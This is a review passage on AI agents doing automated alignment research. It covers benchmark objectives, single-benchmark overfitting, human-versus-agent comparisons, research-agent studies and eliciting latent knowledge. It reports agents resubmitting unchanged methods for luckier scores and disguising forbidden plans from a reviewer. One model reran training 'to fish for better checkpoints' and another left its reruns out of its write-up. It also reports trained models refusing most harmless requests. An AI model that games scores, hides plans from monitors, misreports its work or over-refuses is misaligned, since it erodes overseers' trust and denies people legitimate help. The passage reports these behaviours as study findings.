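The agents' objective was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method leaves any benchmark at or below its original score, the result is zero. The table compares this objective with an ordinary average for hypothetical methods.

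| Share closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 40% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 90%, 90%, 2% | 60.7% | 25.3% |
| 92%, 90%, 2% | 61.3% | 25.5% |
| 90%, 90%, 4% | 61.3% | 31.9% |
| 90%, 90%, 0% | 60.0% | 0% |

From the scores in the second row, two extra points on a strong benchmark raise the geometric mean by only 0.2 points, while two on the weak one raise it by 6.6. The ordinary average rises by the same amount in both cases. An agent optimizing the geometric mean therefore gains most by raising its weakest score.

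The drawback is that a method that fixes two benchmarks and does nothing for the third scores zero, the same as one that fixes none. The Royal Road function has a similar plateau, where seven correct bits in a block earned no more than none. To offset this, the server also returned the share closed on each benchmark, so an agent could see partial progress that the overall score did not show.

### Climbing a single benchmark

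To find out whether the agents needed several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues ran one prompt-injection team on a single benchmark and then tested its best method on two others. The method closed 70.9% of the gap on the original benchmark but only 2.0% on the second. On the third it made the model worse, widening the gap by 11.9%.

The researchers repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimizing for a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% or 79.2% of the gap, depending on the team's benchmark. When the researchers tried each team's winning method on benchmarks the team had not optimized for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

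Each team made good progress on its own score, so these searches were not stuck at a local optimum. The problem was the score, because a model could do well on one set of jailbreaks without resisting jailbreaks in general. More exploration would not have fixed this, since an agent free to choose any method but given only one benchmark would still have kept whichever method suited that benchmark.

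A model can pass a jailbreak test by refusing every request, and many of the agents' methods pushed models toward doing so. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones closed 28.6%. With the most extreme method, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, and the required minimum was 58%.

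The same problem appeared when the researchers had teams of twelve agents work on ten safety problems at once in two larger models. A plain geometric mean would give zero to any method that left one of the ten measures unimproved, so they took the geometric mean over the measures that improved and multiplied it by the fraction that improved. A method that closed half the gap on one measure and did nothing for the other nine would score 0.1 × 50% = 5%. On the smaller model, which had 32 billion parameters, the best acceptable method scored 21.6. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten measures, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods they rejected in that run, 69 had this fault.

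Several benchmarks and a check on refusals are a good defence against a misleading score, but people have to anticipate the side effects, and a loose check can miss them. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, arithmetic and the ability to follow detailed instructions, and rejected a method only for a statistically clear decline. With 200 test prompts, instruction-following could fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before the decline was statistically clear. It fell in all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

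### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for the same benchmarks. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The research team then implemented each idea and trained the target model with it three times.

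The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, on average 6.4 hours after the agents' first proposal. At $4 an hour for each of five agents, that is about $130 in model fees, excluding GPUs. A person who used all eight hours cost $1,200.

The comparison favours the agents because the researchers never saw results and could not revise their ideas. None of the nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored above zero. An agent whose first attempt failed like this could see which benchmark or check caused the failure and try again. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest. On deception, Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, which is an impressive result for a proposal that nobody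 had tested.

The agents' methods generalised better than those from the weak-to-strong study. For every alignment failure, the top method also improved the model on a hidden benchmark that no agent had optimised against, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did well on nearly all the tests with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and then judges the responses. In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The result is weaker evidence than the hidden benchmarks because Sonnet 5 had been optimising against that same audit.

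### Did broader searches score higher?

Chen and colleagues sorted the agents' methods into families drawn from the literature and used entropy to track the variety in each run, as Wen and colleagues had. Variety stayed roughly level, declining slightly, while scores kept rising. Chen and colleagues conclude that how broadly the agents explored did not correlate with how much their scores improved.

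That finding is weaker than it sounds, because if variety hardly changes during a run, it can't explain much of the change in the score. A large increase in variety might still matter. Comparing the ten runs doesn't help either, because the problems differ so much in difficulty. In three runs, the agents kept exploring to the end, and their final scores were 57% (privacy violation), 40% (hallucination) and 96% (reward hacking).

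Chen and colleagues also report that runs reached about 80% of their final score a quarter of the way through, and they call this exploratory phase the productive part. The timing alone does not show that exploration was responsible, because any search, broad or narrow, tends to find the easy improvements first.

For each failure, the agents mostly settled on one published technique. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. But on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents began by training models to imitate good answers and switched to preference optimisation once it scored higher.

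These percentages also don't show some of the variety within families. About three quarters of the sycophancy methods used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes. The agents typically used it to push the model away from sycophantic answers, then trained the model on the resulting answers. The winning method worked this way, but it is in the same family as methods that used no steering.

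Another test on sycophancy suggests that the range of permitted methods mattered more than the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues reran the search with restrictions:

| What the agents could change | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Training data only, from public sources | 6.0% |
| Training data only, from any permitted source | 4.5% |
| Any permitted data, plus one extra term in the training objective | 18.7% |
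| Anything the main rules allowed | 26.4% |

The extra term kept the trained model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy of the original. The run that scored 4.5% proposed more methods than any other, so it did not fail because it tried too few. Gideoni and colleagues had found something similar when they rewrote a mathematical problem to cover a larger class of functions and every search method improved. Each row comes from a single run, so the difference between 4.5% and 6.0% means little, but the increase to 18.7% is large.

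### Starting from human ideas

Chen and colleagues also used the 30 human ideas as starting points. They launched 30 new runs with one idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own ideas. The agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully and then improve it, but they could abandon it after a fair trial if something else clearly worked better. The two groups ended with similar scores.

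This comparison is large for research on AI agents. All five agents in a team received the same idea, so the comparison tests who should choose the first idea, not whether a team benefits from variety. It also doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because agents in both groups had read a survey of human research before they started.

A smaller experiment on jailbreaks did test variety. The researchers ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one, and seven in which each agent had a different one. The three groups' scores were too close to tell apart, though the teams without a human idea finished slightly ahead.

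The different ideas broadened the search at first. Early on, teams with five ideas had an entropy of 1.9 bits, equivalent to about 3.7 equally popular families, and teams with a shared idea had 1.5 bits, or about 2.8 families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three groups were near 0.4 bits, or about 1.3 families.

The experiment therefore shows that a brief increase in variety did not help. It can't show whether lasting variety would have, because no team had it. The teams' starting points also overlapped. The researchers had only seven human ideas for jailbreaks and drew five at random for each team, so any two teams shared at least three. The ideas were not especially strong either, as the best closed only 10% of the gap.

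### Requiring surprising methods

In two further runs, on sycophancy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues let agents train a model only if their method was surprising. A judge model searched the literature and rated from 1 to 100 how much the method would surprise a researcher who knew the field, and a proposal needed more than 60 to pass. Agents could resubmit as often as they liked, and benchmark scores still determined which method won.

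This reverses Lehman and Stanley's minimal-criteria novelty search, which sets a basic requirement and then rewards novelty. Here novelty was the requirement, and the score guided the search among the methods that met it. The filter compared each method with published work but not with the other agents' methods, so all five agents could have passed it with versions of the same surprising idea.

| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
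|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the winning method, without the filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the winning method, with the filter | 64 | 66 |
| Novelty of the human idea used for comparison | 36 | 41 |
| Benchmark score with the filter | higher | about the same |
| Petri audit with the filter | worse | much better |

Some rise in novelty was inevitable, since the filter rejected everything the judge found predictable. But benchmark scores were at least as high with the filter, even though it excluded the standard techniques that nearly all agents had otherwise used on these two problems. Those techniques were evidently not the only good ones, and perhaps not the best.

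The audit results are harder to interpret. On power seeking, the surprising method was far safer than the ordinary one in audits of every length, although the benchmarks rated the two about equal. On sycophancy, the surprising method won on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than no training. In both cases, benchmark scores alone would not have identified the method that did better in the audit. With one filtered run per problem, these results can't establish whether novelty helps on average, but they are a good reason to audit a surprising method before using it.

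Another set of audits raises doubts about small differences near the top of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different points on the deception leaderboard, using a scale on which lower is safer. The original model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the winner improved on the original model by 6.6 points and the middle method by 6.2. Optimising further against the benchmarks may have added little safety, or such small models may already have been close to their limit. Either way, two ways of organising a search could differ in their final benchmark scores and still produce equally safe models.

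### Why did directions help in one study and not the other?

Wen and colleagues found that assigning directions raised the final score by at least 0.28, on a scale where 1 means closing the whole gap. Their experiment differed from the jailbreak experiment in several ways.

| | Weak-to-strong study | Jailbreak teams |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per team | 9 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 5 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Starting points | short and vague | complete written methods |
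| Preparation | working code for earlier methods | a survey of the literature by other agents |
| Best existing result | 0.23, from methods the researchers tuned | 10%, from an untested human idea |
| Did different starting points keep the team spread out? | yes | for about 20 methods |
| Teams of each kind | 1 | 7 |

One possible explanation is that agents benefit from vague directions but not from specific ideas. During development, Wen and colleagues got much worse results from a large pool of specific ideas than from vague directions, which fits this explanation. A vague direction, such as using interpretability tools, gives an agent many things to try before it has to leave its area. A complete method can fail in an afternoon, and the agent can then copy whoever is leading. That would explain why variety disappeared so quickly in the jailbreak teams. But Chen and colleagues did not give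 any team vague directions, so their data cannot confirm it.

The newer model may also have needed less help, possibly because it was better at picking a family of methods worth settling on. Wider exploration on its own would not explain this, since the jailbreak teams without human ideas ended up with barely more than one family. Testing the explanation would require running both models on the same problem, with and without directions.

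The literature survey could have made the directions redundant by showing every agent a range of approaches at the start. There is a little evidence that the survey helped. In sycophancy runs without internet access, agents with a survey closed 29.4% of the gap and agents without one closed 20.7%. However, these are single runs, and Chen and colleagues say that repeated runs of the same set-up differ by more than this. This explanation also predicts that directions help agents without a survey, which they did not test.

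The most appealing explanation is that the ten failures already had good remedies. When a published technique works, a team loses little by converging on it, and the main task is to refine it. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. Weak-to-strong supervision had no such remedy. The best existing method reached only 0.23, so a team had more to lose by converging early.

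The result with the novelty filter is some evidence against this explanation. On sycophancy, the agents converged almost completely on the standard technique, but it closed only 26% of the gap, the lowest figure of the ten, and the filtered run did better. A known remedy may make convergence less harmful on average, but a team can still settle on a well-known method when a less obvious one would score higher.

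Finally, the benefit in the weak-to-strong study may have been partly luck, because it comes from only one team of each kind, while the jailbreak result comes from seven.

The existing data can't separate these explanations, because nearly everything changed between the two studies. They do rule out the claim that different starting points always help, and they don't support giving agents complete human-written methods on problems like these. Whether it helps to keep a team spread out for a whole run remains open. A useful next experiment would be to give some of the jailbreak teams vague directions and measure both their scores and how long they stay apart.

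### Failures with no benchmark

Reward hacking by the agents themselves was rarer than in the weak-to-strong study. After each run, a monitoring model read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In other cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The count includes only what the monitor could detect, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on a high score might hide its cheating better.

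Chen and colleagues see a more basic limit in the choice of problems. All ten failures had public benchmarks because researchers had already noticed them, named them and worked out how to provoke them. Other failures may lack a benchmark because they are too new, or too minor in today's models for anyone to have thought one worthwhile, but they could become dangerous in a more capable model. In those cases, they write, the agents "have nothing to hill-climb against".

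Their proposed remedies would create the missing scores. One is a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Another is a model that uses the failures of earlier AI systems to forecast those of the next generation. The first still depends on someone finding the examples. The second learns from recorded failures, so it may do poorly on new kinds.

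## Research questions that come without a score

Chen and colleagues had benchmarks for all ten of their alignment failures, but much research begins with only a question, such as why a model hallucinates or whether a network makes plans. An agent can still run experiments on such a question, but it has to judge for itself whether each experiment brought it closer to an answer.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers. They then asked an author of each paper to grade the result like a submission to a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far those personas can be controlled. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a model for tables has drifted from what the model can handle. Neither paper was public, so the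 agents could not look up the answers.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, GPU time and open access to the web. The agents surveyed the literature, fixed broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote full papers. They got past every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that ran them, which the researchers patched by hand. Most of the researchers' colleagues had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

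### Good ideas dropped too early

Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The agents tested these hypotheses on small data sets they had picked by hand or made up, and dropped most of the hypotheses after a single failure. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and, with more than 100 hours left, settled on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, so each rejection left them with a less interesting one.

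A quick test can miss an idea that works. Suppose two of six approaches would succeed, and a quick test detects a working approach 30% of the time. The agent then has a 49% chance (0.7²) of discarding both good approaches. If the test detected 80% of working approaches, the chance would be 4%. Something similar happened in program searches that abandoned a new kind of kernel because its first version was slow.

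The agents did get warnings. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, and over about fifteen rounds an agent's own reviewer never once recommended acceptance. These reviews raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. So they had a usable sign that the work was going badly, but they didn't go back and try something else. (How good the sign was is unclear. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.)

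Unlike the weak-to-strong study, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims that their experiments did not support.

Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon, which they disclose as a possible bias. Agents had to submit a paper whether or not they had found anything, which may also have encouraged negative results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same faults. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving little to test the one it chose.

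### Making agents stay with an idea

Du and Chung (2026) got better results from Station, a simulated research community described in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* Six agents, built on models from three companies, choose their own directions, run experiments, write to one another and publish papers in an internal archive. A run lasts 300 ticks, and each agent gets one turn per tick.

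For open-ended questions, Du and Chung added two rules. First, each agent must submit a research proposal to a supervisor, another agent that may not run experiments or suggest topics. Once the supervisor approves the proposal, the agent must stay with it for at least 60 ticks, a fifth of the run. The supervisor rejects nearly every request to switch earlier. Second, every 50 ticks each agent must stop and review its own work as an outside expert would, asking, for instance, whether a human researcher would find it interesting.

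The 60-tick rule could help even agents that commit themselves too soon, like those that Kirgis and colleagues studied. Those agents discarded their better ideas too early, and the rule makes that difficult. Kirgis and colleagues had also set a minimum of 48 hours for exploration, but they let another agent waive it. In Station, several agents work on different proposals, and each explores its own in depth. That might also keep a team working on different ideas for longer than the jailbreak teams did, although Du and Chung did not measure this.

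Du and Chung tested Station on the questions of three published papers. Before any runs, they divided each paper's results into 10 to 12 separate findings. The agents received the question and the necessary models or software, but not the findings or internet access. A finding counted as recovered if the agents' final report stated something equivalent and backed it with evidence. A language model did the marking, and it agreed with one of the original authors on 64 of 66 sampled judgements.

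They ran two other systems for at least as much experiment time. OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2 has a lead agent that delegates work, and AI Scientist-v2 searches a tree of experiments. The ranges for AI Scientist-v2 cover three language models.

| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a network trained on a box-pushing game make plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
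| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks store information over time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The prompt for Codex was adapted from the one OpenAI had used for the cycle double cover proof, including its rules for keeping approaches varied. With those rules, the earlier attempt to prove an exact theorem succeeded, but Codex made little progress here.

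After only 100 ticks, Station had used about as much output as Codex on the first question and had already recovered 72.4% of the findings, so its lead did not come simply from generating more text. But the systems differ in many other ways, such as Station's use of models from several companies, and Du and Chung do not credit its lead to any single feature.

Removing both of the new rules lowered recovery on the box-pushing question from 75.8% to 57.9%, or by about two findings out of eleven. The largest losses were among experiments that altered the network's internal plans to change its behaviour, which require finding the plans first. Without the rules, the agents tended to keep finding new representations without using them. Projects also became shorter, averaging 55.5 ticks instead of 67.

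This is useful evidence for persistence, but it comes from three runs of each version on one question and can't show which rule mattered. Du and Chung also report that agents followed 71.7% of the self-reviews with experiments that deepened or checked the current direction, but give no figure for how often agents did this without a review. Longer runs hardly helped, as Station had recovered 61.2% across the three questions after 100 ticks and 62.7% after 300.

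The recovery rates somewhat overstate the agents' ability, for two reasons. First, some of the models may have seen the box-pushing paper in training, since it appeared in April 2025 and some of their training data is more recent. Second, an agent that is given a network and asked whether the network makes plans can guess that there is something to find. People had already done the work of choosing a question with an interesting answer.

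### The streetlight effect

The streetlight effect is the habit of working on what is easy to investigate instead of what matters most. The name comes from an old joke about a man who dropped his keys somewhere dark but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there.

Station's lowest score was on the question about recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time. The original paper explained how such networks represent past inputs and how they forget them. The agents had to train the networks themselves, and although they had no assigned score, they often drifted into improving how much a network could remember. Du and Chung suggest that this was easier because memory performance gives a clear number after every experiment. The agents recovered about half of the findings on how networks divide a limited memory, but only 7.4% of those on how nonlinear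 networks forget.

The other questions show the same pattern in a milder form. On the structure of language-model outputs, Station recovered every finding that established the structure but only 18.5% of those that used it, for example to predict a model's output for one text from its outputs for others. An agent can establish the structure by measuring it, but to use it, the agent also has to work out what the measurement is good for.

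Du and Chung also looked at what the agents chose to pursue beyond the published results. One of the box-pushing paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with its findings. That author gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, commenting that they dwelt on minor details that would reveal little about the main question. The ratings reflect only one person's taste. They are also weak evidence about the agents' proposals as a whole, because they exclude the overlapping ones, which the author would probably have liked best. They do suggest that the agents made poor use of much of their freedom.

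The agents did better on two broader questions that had no paper to match. One was about subliminal learning, in which a model passes a preference, such as liking cats, to a second model through training data made up only of numbers. The agents studied LoRA, a way to fine-tune a model by training a small set of added weights, whose "rank" limits how complex the change can be. They found that the preference transferred best at intermediate ranks. At a high rank, the second model named cats about 4% of the time, slightly less than before training. Training only the first half of its layers raised this to 30%, and Du and Chung later saw the same pattern with four other animals.

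Human researchers had already reported the effect of rank independently, though Du and Chung believe the repair is new. Lawrence Feng later found that the effect disappears with enough data and a learning rate tuned for each rank, so both the agents' finding and the earlier human one hold only in particular settings.

The other question was how to reduce hallucinations in models that read images. The agents halved the output of one component in a model's last two layers while it processed the prompt, and correct answers rose from 28 to 35 out of 40. When Du and Chung tried this on 1,000 new examples, the same model improved by only 0.8 percentage points, although another model gained 12.7. For both questions, Du and Chung had read through the agents' output themselves and picked out what looked promising, as visitors to Picbreeder did.

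### When there is a score but no known method

Automated research faces other obstacles besides a missing score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a new way of training language models and were given clear measures of success. The standard was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper on this method, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to beat a strong older one.

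On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying techniques it already knew. Its method also slowed training, and at equal training times the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. When progress stalled, both models repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a good score more likely by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out.

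This seems to contradict the weak-to-strong study, in which agents with a score far outdid two researchers. Part of the explanation may be that those researchers had spent a week tuning older methods, whereas here the agents had to match an invention good enough to publish. The difficulty also went beyond coming up with the idea, since two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised the human method and still failed to match its results.

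### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, divides research taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. TasteVal measures only the last two. It has eight AI research tasks, each with a fixed problem and a score. The model under test decides which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries them out. The measure is

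multiplier = computing time an expert needs for a given score / computing time the model needs for the same score

A model with a multiplier of 2 needs half the GPU-hours an expert needs to reach the same score, for example 20 instead of 40. Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost. With only eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead could be slight or very large. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled about every 15 months, so models have improved more at reaching a given result quickly than at reaching better results.

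TASTE, a benchmark that Anthropic published in August 2026, comes closer to the problem of choosing what to work on. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers compared them. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with the benchmark 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time.

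Even a score of 60% may be mostly luck. A model that guesses will score 50% on average, with a standard error of about five points. Anthropic tested roughly 20 models, and if that many all guessed, the best of them should score about 60%.

TasteVal and TASTE differ in more than whether the task has a score. In TasteVal, a model runs an experiment, sees the result and tries again, while in TASTE it gives one opinion on a document. TASTE also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody has carried out both proposals in each pair to see which led to better research. If the proposals were similar in quality, the right answer may often be a matter of opinion.

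But a test in political science points to the same conclusion. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading scholar in the field and found that the newest models design better studies but mostly fail to pick better questions.

### Steering by signs of learning

If final results are rare and agents judge their own progress badly, an experimenter could give them a sign of progress that is easier to obtain. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from fuzz testing, which finds bugs by feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs. Very few inputs crash a program, so a fuzzer that looked only for crashes would nearly always be searching without feedback. Modern fuzzers also record coverage, meaning which parts of the code each input ran. An input that reaches new code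 is worth altering further, even if it didn't crash anything.

In fuzzing, coverage steers the search, but only a crash or another detected fault counts as a bug. He and colleagues want the same division in automated research. The agent would use a signal of learning to choose its next experiment, and a protected test that it can't query during its search would determine what counts as a discovery. The signal should be easy enough to measure after every experiment, correlate with real progress, and be hard to exploit. An experiment that rules out one of two explanations should score well, and a surprising result that settles nothing should score badly.

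Their example uses DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark of simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. An agent sets up experiments, watches particles move, and submits a law with an explanation. The benchmark checks the law against unseen trajectories and has a judge grade the explanation. They first went through 31 old runs and found two kinds of failure. Some agents submitted a law that did not fit their own data, while others submitted a wrong law that fit all their data because they had tested only conditions in which the right and wrong laws make the same predictions.

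They then gave an agent two readings after each experiment. The first, surprise, is the gap between the current law's predictions and the data, measured in units of the noise (σ). If the noise is 0.1 and the law predicts 5.37 where the agent measured 5.00, the gap is 3.7σ. A correct law would be off by that much in only about one in 4,600 measurements. One of the old runs had ended with a law that was this far from its data.

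The second reading, the envelope, is the range of conditions tried so far. Suppose a force weakens as 1/*r*², and a rival law multiplies this by e^(−*r*/100). Between distances of 1 and 2, the two laws differ by at most 2%, which noise could easily hide. At a distance of 100, they differ by 63%. If an agent sees that it has tried only distances from 1 to 2, it has a reason to test larger ones.

He and colleagues compared two runs of the same agent in a world with three hidden kinds of particle.

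| | Without the readings | With the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Laws fitted | 12 | 12 |
| Closest fit to its own data | more than 20 times the noise level | about twice the noise level |
| Error on unseen trajectories | passed | about 90 times smaller |
| Explanation (0.75 needed) | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With the readings, the agent got stuck at first, as it had without them. In the fourth round, it noted that the misfit was far larger than the noise. Instead of collecting more of the same data, it tested whether different kinds of particle produce and respond to the force differently. It then identified all three kinds and the ratio of their strengths, 1 : 3 : −2.

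This is one pair of runs in one world, and He and colleagues call it an existence proof. If the agent solved this world half the time with or without the readings, a pair like this would still turn up one time in four. The reading that changed the agent's course, surprise, was also the less novel of the two. It measures how badly a law fits the data, which most scientists would call a score. The agent could already have calculated it from the information it had, so the benefit may have come from making the agent look. He and colleagues report that when they put the same readings at the top of the prompt, an agent went a whole run without mentioning them. In the version that worked, the agent had to acknowledge them before each step.

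They also discuss the objection that this is novelty search under another name. They answer that a fuzzer reads coverage directly from the running program, while people design a behaviour description by hand to represent progress towards the goal. That distinction is fair for software but less convincing for physics, where somebody had to list the conditions that make up the envelope, and a question about language models has no obvious list. Coverage doesn't guarantee results even in fuzzing, since the fuzzer that covers the most code doesn't necessarily find the most bugs.

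The case for a protected test is stronger, because it does not depend on finding the right signal. He and colleagues cite an analysis of agents that entered machine-learning competitions and submitted whichever solution scored best on their own validation data. Picking the solution that did best on the hidden test would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Nobody can pick that way in practice, but the gap shows how much the score that guides a search can differ from the score on the hidden test. Such a test is harder to build for open-ended questions. Africa and Nguyen in effect served as the protected test when they reviewed the two papers for Kirgis and colleagues, and they could judge the answers because they had spent months on the same questions.

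### Who sets the question?

He and colleagues limit their proposal to problems that somebody has already stated. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that nearly all current systems share this limit. They divide science into answering given questions and coming up with good ones, and they think developers of AI agents have concentrated on the first.

They would call an agent curious only if it predicts how the world will respond to its actions, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions for what it expects to learn, and keeps what it has learned after the original observations are gone. For open-ended curiosity, they add that the agent must decide for itself what to investigate.

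Ordinary trial and error does not meet the third condition. Suppose an agent has two equally likely theories about a new material and can run one of two experiments. In the first, the chance of a positive result is 90% under one theory and 10% under the other, so the result would provide 0.53 bits of information on average about which theory is right. In the second, the chances are 60% and 50%, and the result would provide 0.007 bits on average, about 70 times less. A curious agent would run the first experiment. An agent that tries varied ideas in no particular order might run either, and asking it for more varied ideas would not help it choose.

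The weaker part of their argument rests on the fact that a language model's weights stay the same while it works. In their view, such an agent only draws different samples from a fixed distribution, whatever it observes. But they accept that a model's predictions can improve as observations build up in its context, which may satisfy the first two conditions, and that an external record could provide the memory. WorldLLM, one of their own examples, meets all four conditions by revising written hypotheses, with no change to the weights. The model that proved the cycle double cover conjecture presumably had fixed weights throughout, so an important discovery does not require meeting a strict definition of curiosity.

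Their point about who sets the question is harder to answer. AlphaEvolve and the AI Scientist choose which candidates to examine and which sub-problems to attack, but a person supplies the problem, which stays fixed during the run. The same is true of Station, whose agents choose their own directions under a question that Du and Chung wrote. Amayuelas and colleagues think AutoDiscovery comes closest to an exception. It picks its own hypotheses with no stated research goal, favouring those where an experiment most changes the model's beliefs, but it works within data sets that people provide.

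Removing that last restriction would be easy, since anyone can tell an agent to choose what to study. The agent would then need a way to recognise a question worth years of work. A large change in its beliefs is not enough to identify one, because the agent can be badly wrong about something that doesn't matter.

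## Fixed goals or room to explore for automated alignment researchers

How much freedom to give automated alignment researchers depends on whether their problem has a signal to steer the search and an acceptance test that people can trust. Some alignment problems have both, while others have little of either.

### Four alignment tasks

| Task | Steering signal | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing sycophancy | Benchmark scores | Hidden benchmarks and audits, fairly good for known forms |
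| Weak-to-strong training | Share of the performance gap recovered | Correct labels on new data, good for the stand-in problem only |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Approval of answers that people can check | None for answers that people can't check |
| Finding unknown failures | Number of planted failures found | Reproducing a reported failure, but no test that none remain |

Sycophancy has the best tests of the four. Chen and colleagues kept three kinds of test separate. Their agents tried to raise scores on one set of benchmarks, the researchers used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and they then audited the chosen method without using the results for selection. The benchmarks and the audit sometimes gave conflicting results, and the researchers did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Still, a method that passes all three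 tests has probably reduced the kinds of sycophancy that researchers know how to provoke.

The score in weak-to-strong training requires correct labels, which researchers have only because they can still check the answers. If a model surpassed its human supervisors, nobody could compute the score. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to the stand-in problem would make it possible to work on problems whose outcomes people cannot grade.

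Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report honestly what it believes about things its users can't check, such as whether a long program has a hidden flaw. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the problem in its first technical report, in 2021, and described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that correct feedback does not guarantee an honest model. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as sound or flawed, and every label is right. An honest model, which reports what it believes about the code, gets a perfect score in training, but so does a model that predicts what the engineer would say. The two differ only on code whose flaws the engineer would miss, and the training data contain no such code. Training that is based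 only on behaviour, and doesn't favour one capable model over another, can therefore produce the model that predicts the engineer.

The result is worse if the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training. If these mistakes make 10% of the labels wrong, a model that is always right and honest scores 90%, while one that predicts the engineer scores 100%. Friedl and colleagues prove that a fully capable model will then always predict its evaluator. Giving agents more freedom in how they search would not help, because the model that predicts the engineer would still score highest.

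The theorem shows that this kind of training can't guarantee an honest model, but it doesn't rule one out. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback, and testing methods on models in which researchers have planted hidden knowledge.

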